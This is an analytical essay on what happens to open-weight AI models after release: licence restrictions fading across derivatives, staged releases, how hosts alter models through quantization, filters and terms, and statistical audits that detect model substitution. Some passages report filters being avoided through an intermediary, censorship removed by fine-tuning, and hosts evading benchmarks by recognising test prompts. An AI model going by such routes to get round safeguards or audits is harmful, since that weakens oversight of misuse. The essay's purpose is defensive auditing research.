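Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often the restrictions remain visible. They collected the public records of 2.14 million models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and used the models' descriptions, tags and names to identify about a million links between a parent model and its derivative. A program then searched the licence texts for restrictions on harmful uses, such as surveillance or malware. On a sample of 200 licences, its results matched the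 checked labels 95% of the time. The researchers found 1,916 original models with such restrictions and followed 133,812 of their descendants through up to ten generations.

On the best-fitting curve, the share of descendant models that still showed the restrictions halved every 1.31 generations. Starting from 100%, that leaves about 59% after one generation, 35% after two and 20% after three. Losses were large in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

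Xu and colleagues also examined whether the public records were complete and consistent enough to show which restrictions applied to a derivative. They were for only 38% of models one generation down. The figure was higher at some points over the next three generations, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. The researchers call the point where it drops below 20%, here the seventh generation, the "governance horizon". A horizon of seven generations makes the problem sound more distant than it is, because most derivatives are only a few generations from the original and the records are already inadequate for 62% of the closest ones.

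Xu and colleagues attribute the loss to the way people make derivatives. Fine-tuning a model automatically preserves most of its abilities, but the licence reaches the next user only if somebody copies it onto the new model's page. They compared this with PyPI, a site for sharing Python software, where programs declare which other packages they depend on. In chains of dependencies starting from strictly licensed packages, average licence strictness fell by more than half within two steps and then roughly levelled off. This only loosely supports their explanation, because they scored how strict the software licences were and didn't apply the same test of whether restrictions had survived.

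They also simulated some remedies. If Hugging Face filled in missing licences by copying them from parent models, the horizon wouldn't move until the site had filled at least half the gaps, because many families have no usable licence further up. A rule that every model must declare a licence worked better. When it covered three quarters of the gaps, the horizon moved to about 20 generations on average, though outcomes varied widely. But this simulation treated a model as restricted whenever no earlier licence could settle the question. That gives a clear answer but doesn't establish what the original developer wanted.

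Studies using other methods have reached similar conclusions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* finds that licences tend to become more permissive from parent to derivative. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) followed models into the applications built with them, and found that only 0.4% of the applications kept the type of licence that restricts a model's use. The rest are not necessarily all violations, because an application's code can have a different licence from the model it uses. But someone who reads only the application's licence will not learn about the model's restrictions.

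None of these figures measures how many people broke a restriction. Xu and colleagues note that a legal duty can persist after every public mention of it has gone, and that a visible restriction may be unenforceable. To enforce a restriction, the releaser has to learn of the forbidden use, identify the person responsible and be willing to go to court. Enforcement is conceivable against a company with a public product, but it is much less likely to stop someone who is writing malware at home and is already prepared to break the criminal law.

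*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises developers who need others to comply with a licence to back it up with contracts or with controls on who can download the files. Moonshot uses contracts, but only for commercial terms and only with large hosts. Without them, its licence might be lost as easily as any other. NVIDIA already describes K3's licence as "Modified MIT", a name Moonshot dropped. K3's size also helps Moonshot, because a fine-tuned version still has 2.8 trillion parameters, and anyone who wants to sell it widely needs the same kind of servers as for the original. Even if the derivative's page omits the licence notice, the likely sellers are companies that Moonshot knows about.

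### Deciding when to publish

A releaser has the most control before publication, and it can choose how long that period lasts. K3 was available only from Moonshot for about eleven days from 16 July 2026. The Indian Express dates the release of the weights to 27 July and *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* dates it to 26 July, possibly because of time zones. Until the release, Moonshot received all the revenue from K3 and could have changed the model for everyone, as it later could with K3.1 Pro. It had promised to publish the weights, but it could still have fixed a fault first.

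The exclusive period ended abruptly. Seven hosts were selling K3 on the day Willison looked, which suggests that at least some had prepared in advance. Moonshot would have had good reason to help them, because it couldn't meet demand alone.

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws in software, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Meanwhile, only selected security partners could use its most sensitive features. Z.ai also published a record of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly given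 safety as the reason for delaying an open release before. Concordia wrote its framework for open-weight models with Z.ai, so he isn't entirely independent, but others can check his claim.

The delay is consistent with that framework. Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open-weight models cannot rely on monitoring or access controls after release, so they should act on signs of dangerous ability earlier than developers of closed models. Two weeks gives defenders some time to repair the flaws that a model finds, but much less than a permanent restriction would. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Once GLM-5.3's weights are public, any protection depends on how well its trained-in refusals hold up.

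Mistral waited longest of the three to publish its weights. It offered Large 4 as a preview through its own API on 6 October, promised the weights by the end of the month, and published them on 29 October, 23 days after the preview. Mistral acknowledges that the model could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted the safeguards accordingly. By Mistral's own measurements, the published model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks.

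A releaser can also publish one version of a model and keep another under closer control. According to news.at, Mistral gives selected partners, including the security company Orange Cyberdefense, access to a specialised variant of Large 4. If Mistral never publishes that variant and runs it only on its own servers, it controls the variant as fully as it would any closed model.

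## What can a host change about a published model?

A company that hosts K3 chooses the precision of the weights, the default system prompt, the sampling settings and the maximum conversation length. It also decides how to handle the model's calls to outside tools, which filters to apply, what to record, which accounts to suspend and when to retire an old version. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that companies often make such changes while keeping the model's public name. Two customers who pay for "Kimi K3" may therefore get different answers to the same question.

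### Settings that affect the answers

A host can quantize a model further to run it on fewer chips. This slightly changes the model's scores for possible next tokens. The top-scoring token usually stays the same, but when it changes, the rest of the answer may change too, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it. Hosts have less to gain from quantizing K3, which Moonshot published mostly at 4 bits, than from quantizing a model published at 16 bits.

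Customers may not know when a host has quantized a model. The French government runs a site where people compare models' answers, and it reaches some of the models through OpenRouter. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the site, warns that some hosts may serve versions at 8 bits or fewer without saying so. For *DiFR* (2025), researchers sent 2,000 prompts to each of five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, and found that some hosts' answers diverged more than others from those of a reference copy. Quantization could explain the difference, but so could harmless variations in how hosts format a prompt.

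The main sampling setting is the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. The program divides every token's score *s* by the temperature *T* before it converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = exp(*sᵢ* ÷ *T*) ÷ sum of exp(*sⱼ* ÷ *T*) over all tokens *j*

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the program picks the first 73% of the time. At 0.5 it picks the first 88% of the time, and at 0 it always does. Low temperatures make answers more repeatable, which matters to anyone testing a model. Hosts set a default temperature and may limit what customers can choose. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested twenty models with questions about companies' annual reports. Requests to Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot model from April 2026, were rejected if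 they set the temperature to 0, so its answers could vary from one attempt to the next.

Leaving out a system prompt also affects a model's answers. The French site at first ran open-weight models without one, while closed models usually came with their developers' instructions. *compar:IA* says this may have put the open-weight models at a disadvantage. One of them, Chocolatine, needed its own system prompt to perform comparably.

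The context length is the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once, including the conversation so far. K3 can handle a million tokens, but a host may set a lower limit because long conversations fill up GPU memory. A limit of 200,000 tokens makes the service unusable for somebody who needs an agent to read 300,000 tokens of code.

Agents also depend on how the host handles tool calls. To search the web or run a program, a model writes a request in a set format. The host's software has to recognise the request and pass it on in a form that the customer's program can read. If the software gets this wrong, the agent may stop or treat the request as an ordinary answer, even though nothing is wrong with the weights. Formatting faults can also affect questions that don't involve tools. Spörer repeatedly received malformed responses to two questions that he sent to GLM-4.7 through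 OpenRouter, and had to send them by another route.

Finally, the host decides which version of a model a name refers to. Spörer ran his 2,967 questions twice under DeepSeek's undated name "deepseek-chat", once for V3.1 and once for V3.2. The answers differed for 1,527 questions, though some of the differences are probably due to chance because he used the default temperature. He could not verify which version had produced either set. Updates can also disrupt work that depends on consistent behavior. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models themselves, reports one member's complaint that unannounced API updates had broken their workflows.

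### Filters outside the model

A host's filters are separate programs that check what customers write and what the model answers. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, worked out where five Chinese chat services apply them. In March 2025 they entered 80 politically sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, five times each. They also decrypted the data that the services sent to their browser, which contained more than the finished page showed.

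The services blocked questions at up to three points. An input filter checks the question before it reaches the model. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu could also stop after a web search, before the model began its answer. An output filter checks the answer as the model generates it and cuts it off if it finds forbidden content. For example, Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's app began to type out information about the Tiananmen Square massacre, then deleted it and suggested another topic.

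Output filters can block answers to harmless questions. DeepSeek's service often blocked its answer to "Who is the leader of China?" because it contained Xi Jinping's name. Output filters are also less predictable than input filters, since the model words its answer differently each time. Ablove and colleagues found 349 cases in which a service cut off its answer to a question at least once, but the service did so on all five attempts in only 29 of them. By contrast, four of the services applied their input filters consistently.

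Kimi blocked 117 of the 240 questions at least once, counting each language separately, and DeepSeek blocked 88. These figures are a poor guide to ordinary use because the researchers chose questions likely to trigger the filters. The services have also changed since. The filters were part of the companies' websites, and the researchers note that the open versions of the models don't have them.

The same model can therefore answer a question through one service and not through another. Spörer documented a case with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot's own API refused 20 of his questions as "high risk". He sent identical requests through NanoGPT, a company that passes requests on to hosts, and received answers to all 20. The questions were purely financial, but they came with extracts from annual reports:

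| Company | Questions refused by Moonshot's API | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Kweichow Moutai, a Chinese state-owned company | 8 | A speech by Xi Jinping, quoted in the report |
| Nintendo | 6 | None apparent |
| Industrial Bank, a Chinese state-owned bank | 4 | Not identified |
| Ralph Lauren | 2 | A mention of protests in Hong Kong |

Moonshot's API, not K2.6's weights, caused these refusals. According to Spörer, NanoGPT sent the requests to the same Moonshot system, so the filter must have applied only to customers who used Moonshot's API directly. Even if NanoGPT had used another host, the weights would not be the cause as long as that host ran the published version. In Spörer's tests, three other Chinese models refused nothing, but he reached all three through intermediaries, so their developers' own services might still have filters.

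A model's weights can also contain political restrictions. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,030 English prompts that DeepSeek R1 refused or met with a stock pro-government answer, but that three models from other developers did not treat as harmful. R1 behaves this way even on a private machine with no outside filter. In a separate test with 30 questions on each of 96 topics, it deflected more than 90% of the questions on 86 topics. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that DeepSeek's own app adds server-side filters. Moving R1 to another host removes those filters but not the restrictions in its weights.

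People who try "DeepSeek R1" at home often run one of the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. Naseh and colleagues found that these models deflected at most 0.3% of the same prompts. Their freer answers come from different weights as well as from the absence of DeepSeek's filters, so home users can easily overestimate the effect of removing the filters.

A host can change the weights too. Perplexity, an AI search company, fine-tuned R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics to make R1-1776. When Naseh and colleagues sent their 10,030 prompts to Perplexity's service, they received no refusals or stock answers of the kind R1 had given. Perplexity announced the change and renamed the model, but a less scrupulous host could serve a modified model under the original name.

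### Comparing 29 hosts

The company QingCheng.AI runs AI Ping, a service that routes customers' requests to different hosts and measures the results. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, used its records from October to December 2025 to compare hosts of open-weight models. They define a hosted service by eight things:

*S* = (*v*, *p*, *π*, *W*, *C*, *L*, *R*, *t*)

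A hosted model service can be defined by the version of the model (*v*), the host (*p*), the format for requests and responses (*π*), the context length (*W*), the prices (*C*), the speed (*L*), the reliability (*R*) and the time of measurement (*t*). Under this definition, two hosts never provide quite the same service, and one host's service can change from week to week. For several models, the wait for the first token was shorter in the last week of the study than in the first week the model was on offer.

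Of the 29 hosts AI Ping listed, 24 offered at least one DeepSeek model and 23 offered V3.1. Most hosts charged within 5% of the developer's own price for popular models, but speed varied much more, and developers' own services were not always the fastest. Some hosts handled over a million requests with fewer than 0.3% slow responses, while others with less traffic had close to 5%. Li and colleagues do not publish the delay that counts as slow, so outsiders can't check those rates.

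Context lengths also differed between hosts of the same model. Li and colleagues treat sufficient context length as a requirement to meet before comparing anything else, because a low price doesn't help a customer whose documents don't fit.

Request formats can also limit a customer's choice of host. Many programs use OpenAI's API format, and others use Anthropic's. The researchers tested which formats 18 hosts accepted. On average, 12.2 hosts per model accepted OpenAI's format, but only 3.6 accepted Anthropic's. Kimi K2 Thinking had the highest support for Anthropic's format, at 50%. Customers whose programs rely on Anthropic's format may have to rewrite them before switching hosts.

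Some hosts reported errors in ways that programs could easily misread. Web services send a status code with each response, and 200 means success. When a request failed, some hosts sent 200 with an empty response, so the customer's program could mistake the failure for an empty answer. Others put an error message inside a response marked as successful, or reported a fault on their own server as a problem with the customer's request. An agent that acts on such a response could skip a step without anyone noticing.

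The study covers the customers and hosts of one company. That company has a commercial interest in the findings, since larger differences between hosts give customers more reason to pay for a service that chooses among them. Several of the researchers disclose that they work on AI Ping. They calculate that routing requests for Qwen3-32B to cheaper hosts cut the cost by 37.8%, from 7,355 to 4,577 yuan, and that routing raised DeepSeek V3.2's average speed by about 90%. But they did not check whether the cheaper or faster hosts gave equally good answers, or whether all of them ran the same weights.

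Li and colleagues report that the largest model family accounted for 32.0% of requests and the top five families for 87.4%. One family's requests may go to many different hosts, so these figures do not mean that a few hosts dominate the market.

### Terms of use

A host's terms can forbid things that the model's licence allows. Databricks, which sells data and AI services to companies, has special terms for the Kimi models it offers. The terms don't name K3 specifically, but they are much stricter than the K3 licence on several points:

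| | Kimi K3 License | Databricks' terms for Kimi models |
|---|---|---|
| Using the model or its output to build a competing product | Allowed, though companies with large hosting businesses need an agreement for commercial use | Forbidden |
| Removing copyright and licence notices | Forbidden when passing on the model | Forbidden |
| Losing access | Moonshot cannot cancel the rights of users who keep to the conditions | Databricks may suspend access at once if it reasonably suspects a breach |

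Suppose a small software company wants to train its own coding assistant on K3's answers. If it runs K3 itself, the licence doesn't stop it. If it gets the answers from a Kimi model through Databricks, the terms ban using them for "any product, service, foundation model, or general-purpose AI system" that competes with Kimi models. The coding assistant could fall under this ban because Kimi models also write code.

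This rule protects Moonshot's business more than Databricks', so Moonshot may have asked for it in an agreement with Databricks, though nothing in the terms confirms this. If Moonshot did ask for it, it has used a host to impose a restriction that its public licence lacks. Databricks can also enforce such a rule more easily than a company that releases a model for anonymous download, because it knows who its customers are and can end their access.

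NVIDIA runs its K3 service under its own trial terms and says the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement governs use of the model. It lists Moonshot's K3 licence only as additional information. A customer who has read that licence therefore doesn't know what either company allows.

### Can customers discipline hosts by leaving?

Supporters of open-weight models can reply that customers don't have to accept a host's changes. A company that dislikes one host of K3 can keep the model and find another host, whereas one that dislikes how OpenAI runs a closed model usually has to switch models. In principle, this choice pushes prices down, lets customers stay with a version that works for them and gives them a second supplier if the first fails, but these benefits depend on how many companies can run the model.

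Hosts appear to compete little on price. Some undercut the developer, as shown by the saving that Li and colleagues calculated for Qwen3-32B, but that model has under 2% as many parameters as K3 and is far cheaper to run. Most prices for popular models stayed close to the developer's, as they did for K3 at launch. Customers may gain more from competition on speed.

Keeping an old version available is also harder for very large models. AI Ping's customers went on using Qwen2.5-72B after newer Qwen models came out, perhaps because they had already tested it with their own software. The weights of Qwen3-32B take up 64 GB at 16 bits, so they fit on one 80 GB GPU. Keeping K3 available requires at least eight B300s, even if only a few customers still want it. Hosts will therefore probably drop old versions of the largest models sooner. Another host could use the published weights to bring such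 a version back, but it would need enough customers to fill the server.

K3 had seven hosts on its first day, which gave customers several alternatives. DeepSeek's 24 hosts suggest that a model with several hundred billion parameters can attract many hosts, though the comparison with K3 isn't fair because the DeepSeek count comes from a different marketplace and some of the models had been out for much longer. It is not yet known how many hosts K3 will attract.

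In practice, customers may also have fewer than seven hosts to choose from. A customer may need a certain format, a long context or servers in a particular country, and only one or two hosts might meet its needs. If a large host withdrew, the others might not have enough spare GPUs to take on its customers. Most potential replacements would also need an agreement with Moonshot, so a dispute with Moonshot could affect several suppliers at once.

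Customers can stop using hosts by running the model themselves, but this is realistic mainly for smaller models. In *Open AI in the Wild*, a forum member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest host. The home K3 machine processed prompts at 50 to 70 tokens per second, so the same job would take it three and a half to five years.

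Customers also can't leave over a problem they haven't noticed. They can see prices and slow responses, but a filter that blocks a few unusual questions is much harder to spot. Spörer found Moonshot's only because he was running a benchmark with thousands of questions. Undisclosed quantization may be even harder to detect.

### What a host can see and stop

A host can read every prompt and answer that passes through its machines, unless it chooses not to keep them. It also knows which account sent each request, when, and usually from which network address, so it can look for patterns across requests. One question about a software flaw is normal for a security engineer, but hundreds of attempts from the same account to break into other people's systems are a reason to investigate. The host can then refuse further requests or suspend the account, which a releaser cannot do to another host's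 customers.

These service-level safeguards cover only the customers of the host that applies them. Someone banned by one company can open an account with another, so the competition that protects ordinary customers also helps people who want to misuse a model. In this respect, K3 is easier to police because it has few hosts, at least if they all act on similar evidence. Intermediaries may weaken the safeguards further, because a host that receives a request through a gateway may know only the gateway's account, not who sent the request. Spörer avoided Moonshot's filter simply by going through an intermediary, although he only wanted answers to financial questions.

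The monitoring that can catch an attacker also reduces ordinary customers' privacy, because it gives the host access to their business plans, medical questions and unpublished code. Ablove and colleagues found that, in March 2025, both Kimi's and DeepSeek's websites sent user and session identifiers to an analytics service run by a subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Baidu's website included the full text of the user's question in requests to its system for checking that users are human. These were consumer websites, and services sold through APIs may handle data differently.

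With an open-weight model, customers can at least choose which host receives their data. A company that doesn't want to send its prompts to Moonshot can use K3 through a host in its own country, if there is one, but it then has to trust that host.

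## How can a customer tell which model a host is running?

A customer who pays for Kimi K3 can't tell from the name alone which weights produced the text they receive. The host could have used a more heavily quantized copy, a fine-tuned version or a much smaller model for some or all requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues call this model substitution in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). A host might do it to save money or to cope with a rush of requests.

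Some sellers substitute models. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) cites a study of "shadow APIs", or unofficial resellers, in which about 46% of the services failed an identity check. One that claimed to sell GPT-5 gave answers matching those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. These figures are a poor guide to K3's established hosts, which have more to lose if they are caught.

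Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues asked several open-weight models such questions 500 times each. The models could usually name their family and developer, but gave reliable answers about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling them to claim to be Llama usually worked.

A host's own labels are also not enough to identify a model. OpenAI attaches a code to its answers meant to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations under six model names over two months and found that none of the names stayed tied to one configuration, even those that included a fixed date. A dishonest host could also attach a false code.

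### Comparing two sets of answers

Alternatively, the customer can send the same prompts to the service and to a reference deployment, which is a copy of the published weights running under known settings. Both will give varied answers, so the customer uses a two-sample test to check whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced this approach for AI services. It uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

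MMD² = average similarity of two service answers + average similarity of two reference answers − 2 × average similarity of one answer from each

A simple measure of similarity is the number of positions where two answers have the same token. If the service runs the genuine model, its answers resemble the reference answers as much as the reference answers resemble each other, so the difference between the two similarities is close to zero.

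Suppose the genuine model answers a yes-or-no question "yes" 90% of the time, and a cheaper model answers "yes" 70% of the time. Two answers from the genuine model match with probability 0.82, two from the cheaper model with probability 0.58, and one from each with probability 0.66. If the host always uses the cheaper model, MMD² is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66, or 0.08.

To find out whether chance could produce such a result, the customer pools all the answers, divides them at random into two new sets and recalculates the statistic. After repeating this a thousand times, the customer counts how many random divisions gave a value at least as large as the original. If fewer than 5% did, the usual conclusion is that the original two sets really differ.

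Gao and her colleagues tried the test on deliberately altered models and typically detected the change 77% of the time with about ten answers per prompt. They then tested 31 commercial services for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had published.

### Why small fractions need many requests

A host that uses the cheaper model for only 10% of requests is much harder to catch. In the example, its service would return "yes" 88% of the time instead of 90%. MMD² falls to 0.0008, a hundredth of its earlier value, because it is proportional to the square of the difference between the two rates.

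The number of requests needed rises accordingly. The second column of the table is for a customer who already knows the 90% figure exactly, accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest host and wants an 80% chance of catching a dishonest one.

| Share of requests substituted | Requests needed if the cheaper model says "yes" less often | Requests needed if 40% of its answers are unmistakable |
|---|---|---|
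| 100% | about 20 | 4 |
| 25% | about 250 | 16 |
| 10% | about 1,470 | 40 |
| 5% | about 5,730 | 80 |

The last column shows how detection gets easier if 40% of the cheaper model's answers contain something the genuine model would never write. One such answer is enough to expose the host, and if the host substitutes the cheaper model on 10% of requests, each request has a 4% chance of producing one. Halving the share of substituted requests doubles the number of requests needed to detect it, rather than quadrupling it. Much of the recent work on detecting substitution is a search for such answers.

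The output of quantized copies is rarely so distinctive. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from 8-bit copies of large Llama models with answers from the originals. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit copy, the MMD test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would flag an honest host. They also trained text classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of several models. The classifiers could not distinguish quantized models from the originals, although an earlier study using the same method had distinguished different models about 98% of the time.

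A host also saves less when it substitutes another model on a smaller fraction of requests. Sending 10% of requests to a cheaper model cuts its computing costs by less than 10%. A host with a single K3 server saves almost nothing, because it still has to keep all of K3 in memory for the other 90%. Partial substitution makes more sense for a host with many servers, because it could then run K3 on fewer of them.

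### Asking for random numbers

Language models are bad at producing random numbers, and their biases differ from model to model. For example, when gpt-oss-120b was asked for random strings of digits with its reasoning set to minimal, it began 41% of them with 274. Zhang and colleagues built a test called IRIS based on these biases.

The auditor first asks a trusted service running the genuine model, and services running other likely models, to produce many short random strings. A program measures how often each symbol occurs, which symbols follow one another and how long the runs of repeated symbols are, and learns from these measurements to estimate which model wrote a string. The auditor then sends the same request to the suspect service and counts the strings that look untypical of the genuine model. Some strings from the genuine model will also look untypical, so the auditor compares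 how often this happens on the two services.

The researchers tried this with 17 models on OpenRouter, simulating substitution by mixing answers from two models. Of the 272 pairings of a claimed model with a substitute, 218 were distinct enough to test. With 80 requests, the test detected substitution 85% of the time on average when the substitute supplied 30% of the answers, 67% of the time when it supplied 20%, and only 30% of the time when it supplied 10%. It wrongly flagged an honest service 1.7% of the time on average, but more than half the time for the worst pairing. Most of the 54 excluded pairings involved a few models, often with a close relative as the substitute, which matters because a host looking for a cheap replacement might well choose a relative.

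Zhang and colleagues also report that about 32 requests are enough to detect 10% substitution. That analysis measured how well scores separated altered services from honest ones, without fixing an alarm threshold in advance, so the 30% detection rate is a better guide to what a customer could expect from a real audit.

IRIS can also sometimes distinguish precision levels. In a controlled test, the researchers ran small Qwen3 models at 4 and 16 bits. At 0.6 billion parameters, 35% of the 4-bit model's strings were atypical of the 16-bit version, and at 4 billion parameters all of them were. The researchers also compared pairs of hosts that advertised the same large model at different precisions. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the score for telling the two hosts apart was 1.00 for a Qwen model, 0.85 for a Llama model and 0.67 for DeepSeek V3.2.

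The comparisons between hosts don't show that precision caused the differences. The researchers admit that each precision came from a different host, so any other setting could be responsible. One of the two Qwen services produced only one or two distinct strings in a hundred attempts, which suggests an unusual sampling setting.

For three open-weight models, IRIS also distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that offered the same model. It perfectly distinguished two hosts of Mistral Nemo that both advertised 8-bit weights. Such differences are evidently normal, so a customer who treated each one as fraud would accuse nearly every host.

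### How an honest host can look dishonest

A host's legitimate choices of settings and software also change the answers. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and to their own copies of two models, with the models set to always pick the most probable token. The services never matched the local copies exactly, even though this setting should remove chance. Differences in hardware and software slightly change the calculations, which can be enough to change a token.

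A model's output also depends on its chat template, a file that arranges a conversation into the format the model learned in training. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of trying to reproduce Kimi K2's tool use, recommends using copies of K2 with updated templates. A host that downloaded K2 early could therefore have the right weights and still handle tools worse than Moonshot does.

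An audit can wrongly flag even the developer's own service. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *API-TAIL* that the developer of Qwen3.8-27B applies a presence penalty, a setting that discourages the model from reusing tokens. When they left penalties out of the settings they counted as legitimate, their test wrongly flagged the service in 27% of audits with short answers.

### Separating settings from substitution

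API-TAIL is designed to tolerate choices such as a different temperature or system prompt, which make all of a service's answers somewhat more or less typical of the model. Occasionally substituting another model leaves most answers unaffected but makes a few very untypical. Mei and colleagues therefore adjust for the general shift before looking for outliers.

The auditor runs the claimed model over each answer and records the probability it would have given to every token. An improbable token has a high "surprisal", defined as minus the logarithm of its probability. The auditor then calculates a score for the whole answer:

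*z* = sum of (surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ √(sum of the variances of surprisal)

An answer from the genuine model should usually score near zero, and scores above 3 should be rare. The auditor recalculates the scores at many temperatures, keeps the temperature that brings their average closest to zero, and counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the auditor simulates audits of honest hosts under 16 to 19 combinations of settings and finds a count that at most 5% of audits exceed under each combination. With 200 requests, the threshold was between five and eight answers scoring above 3.

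The researchers tested 26 services for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it that they had classed as honest, and wrongly accused each one in at most 6.9% of audits. To measure detection, they mixed answers from other models into answers they had generated with the claimed model. The table gives the detection rates for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests and answers of up to 400 tokens.

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
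|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Models from other families were easy to detect, but the previous release of the same model was much harder to detect. The last two rows are for the same substitute served by two companies, so a host's settings can also hide a substitution.

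The MMD test never detected 10% substitution when its thresholds were set for the same range of honest settings. The researchers had adapted it to use two answers per prompt, which put it at a disadvantage, but it also failed in a separate check with ten. A test that must allow for many honest settings becomes much less sensitive unless it corrects for them, as API-TAIL does with temperature.

API-TAIL is less useful for detecting heavy quantization. Services that openly used 4-bit weights passed nearly every audit with short answers. With long answers, the three 4-bit Qwen services still passed, but the 4-bit Gemma services failed between 2% and 53% of audits. Most of the Gemma services also ignored the customer's temperature setting, so it is unclear whether quantization caused the failures. One Qwen service that openly added its own system prompt failed 99% of audits with long answers.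 The test may therefore miss a cheaper, quantized copy of the right model and flag an honest host that uses an unusual system prompt.

### What changes when the model has 2.8 trillion parameters

An auditor using API-TAIL has to run the model that the host claims to be running. For a model with 27 or 31 billion parameters, scoring 200 answers takes two to eight minutes on one data-centre GPU, and the host charges less than $0.16 for the requests. For K3, the auditor would need at least eight B300 GPUs.

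The auditor can't easily get the probabilities from a host instead. None of the services that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 reported probabilities for more than the 20 most likely tokens. Substitutes are detectable mostly through tokens to which the genuine model assigns a low probability. When Mei and colleagues restricted API-TAIL to the top 20 tokens, its detection rate for 10% substitution fell from 69% to 8% on the long-answer test with the previous Qwen release.

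Setting the alarm threshold would cost more than the audit itself. For Gemma, the researchers generated about 1,000 answers of up to 400 tokens under each of 18 combinations of settings, or up to 7.2 million tokens in total. Generating that many tokens with K3 on 32 rented H100s would cost about $870 at the roughly $121 per million tokens estimated above, and more if K3's reasoning made its answers longer. A company that spends heavily on K3, or a group of customers, could afford that, but few individuals would pay it to check a $50 bill.

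A home machine would not be an adequate substitute, because at four tokens per second it would need three weeks to generate 7.2 million tokens. It would also be running a 2-bit copy of the model, so the auditor would be comparing the host's answers with those of an altered version.

### Using the releaser's service as the reference

An auditor can use IRIS without running a large model, as long as they have access to a service they trust. For K3, the obvious choice is Moonshot's own service. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the strictest version of their test needs at least 3,000 reference answers to limit false alarms to 5% in an audit of 50 requests. If K3 wrote 500 tokens for each answer, they would cost about $23 at Moonshot's prices.

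This is probably the most practical check for an ordinary customer. If the model reasons before it answers, the customer has to use the same reasoning setting with both services, because changing only the amount of reasoning set off the alarm in 61% of audits.

The customer also has to trust Moonshot to run the published weights under ordinary settings. Spörer found that Moonshot's API applied a filter to K2.6 that customers of an intermediary did not encounter. If Moonshot's service and another host's differ, the test can't show which one departed from the published model. Moonshot competes with the other hosts, so it benefits if customers blame them for every difference.

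Customers can rely less on Moonshot by comparing several hosts with one another. If six hosts give similar answers and a seventh doesn't, the seventh is worth checking. But several hosts may use the same software and make the same mistake, so the outlier may be the only correct one.

### Tests from the releaser

Moonshot also publishes tests for hosts of its models. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the model's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own API. It measures two things:

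- Trigger similarity is how closely the host's model agrees with Moonshot's about when to call a tool. It combines the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's model also made with the share of Moonshot's calls that the host's model also made.
- Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls that follow the required format.

Customers can run a similar test themselves. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* packages 2,000 of the prompts, half of Moonshot's set, with the official answers for comparison.

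In November 2025, Moonshot tested services running Kimi K2 Thinking. Its standard service made 1,958 tool calls and the host Fireworks made 1,703, all in the correct format. Moonshot also measured trigger similarity, which is how closely a service matches the standard one in when it calls tools. It lists its own faster service only as 73% or more. Some disagreement is expected because the test used a temperature of 1, which makes responses vary between runs, so the measure is more useful for finding broken services than for proving which weights a host uses.

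Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a newer set of tests that covers more kinds of fault. The tests include image questions, programming tasks, and long mathematics problems that can expose quantization errors missed by shorter tests. Moonshot gives hosts early access to models so that they can find faults before customers do, and it plans a public leaderboard. Customers can't repeat the programming test because Moonshot hasn't published it.

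These tests mainly help honest hosts that want to fix their services. A dishonest host could recognise the public prompts, answer them with the genuine model and use a cheaper one for everything else. Cai and colleagues call this benchmark evasion. A customer can make this evasion harder by adding private prompts that resemble normal work and sending them from an ordinary account. Customers who instead rely on Moonshot's published scores have to trust Moonshot to report them fairly and each host to treat Moonshot's test requests like any others.

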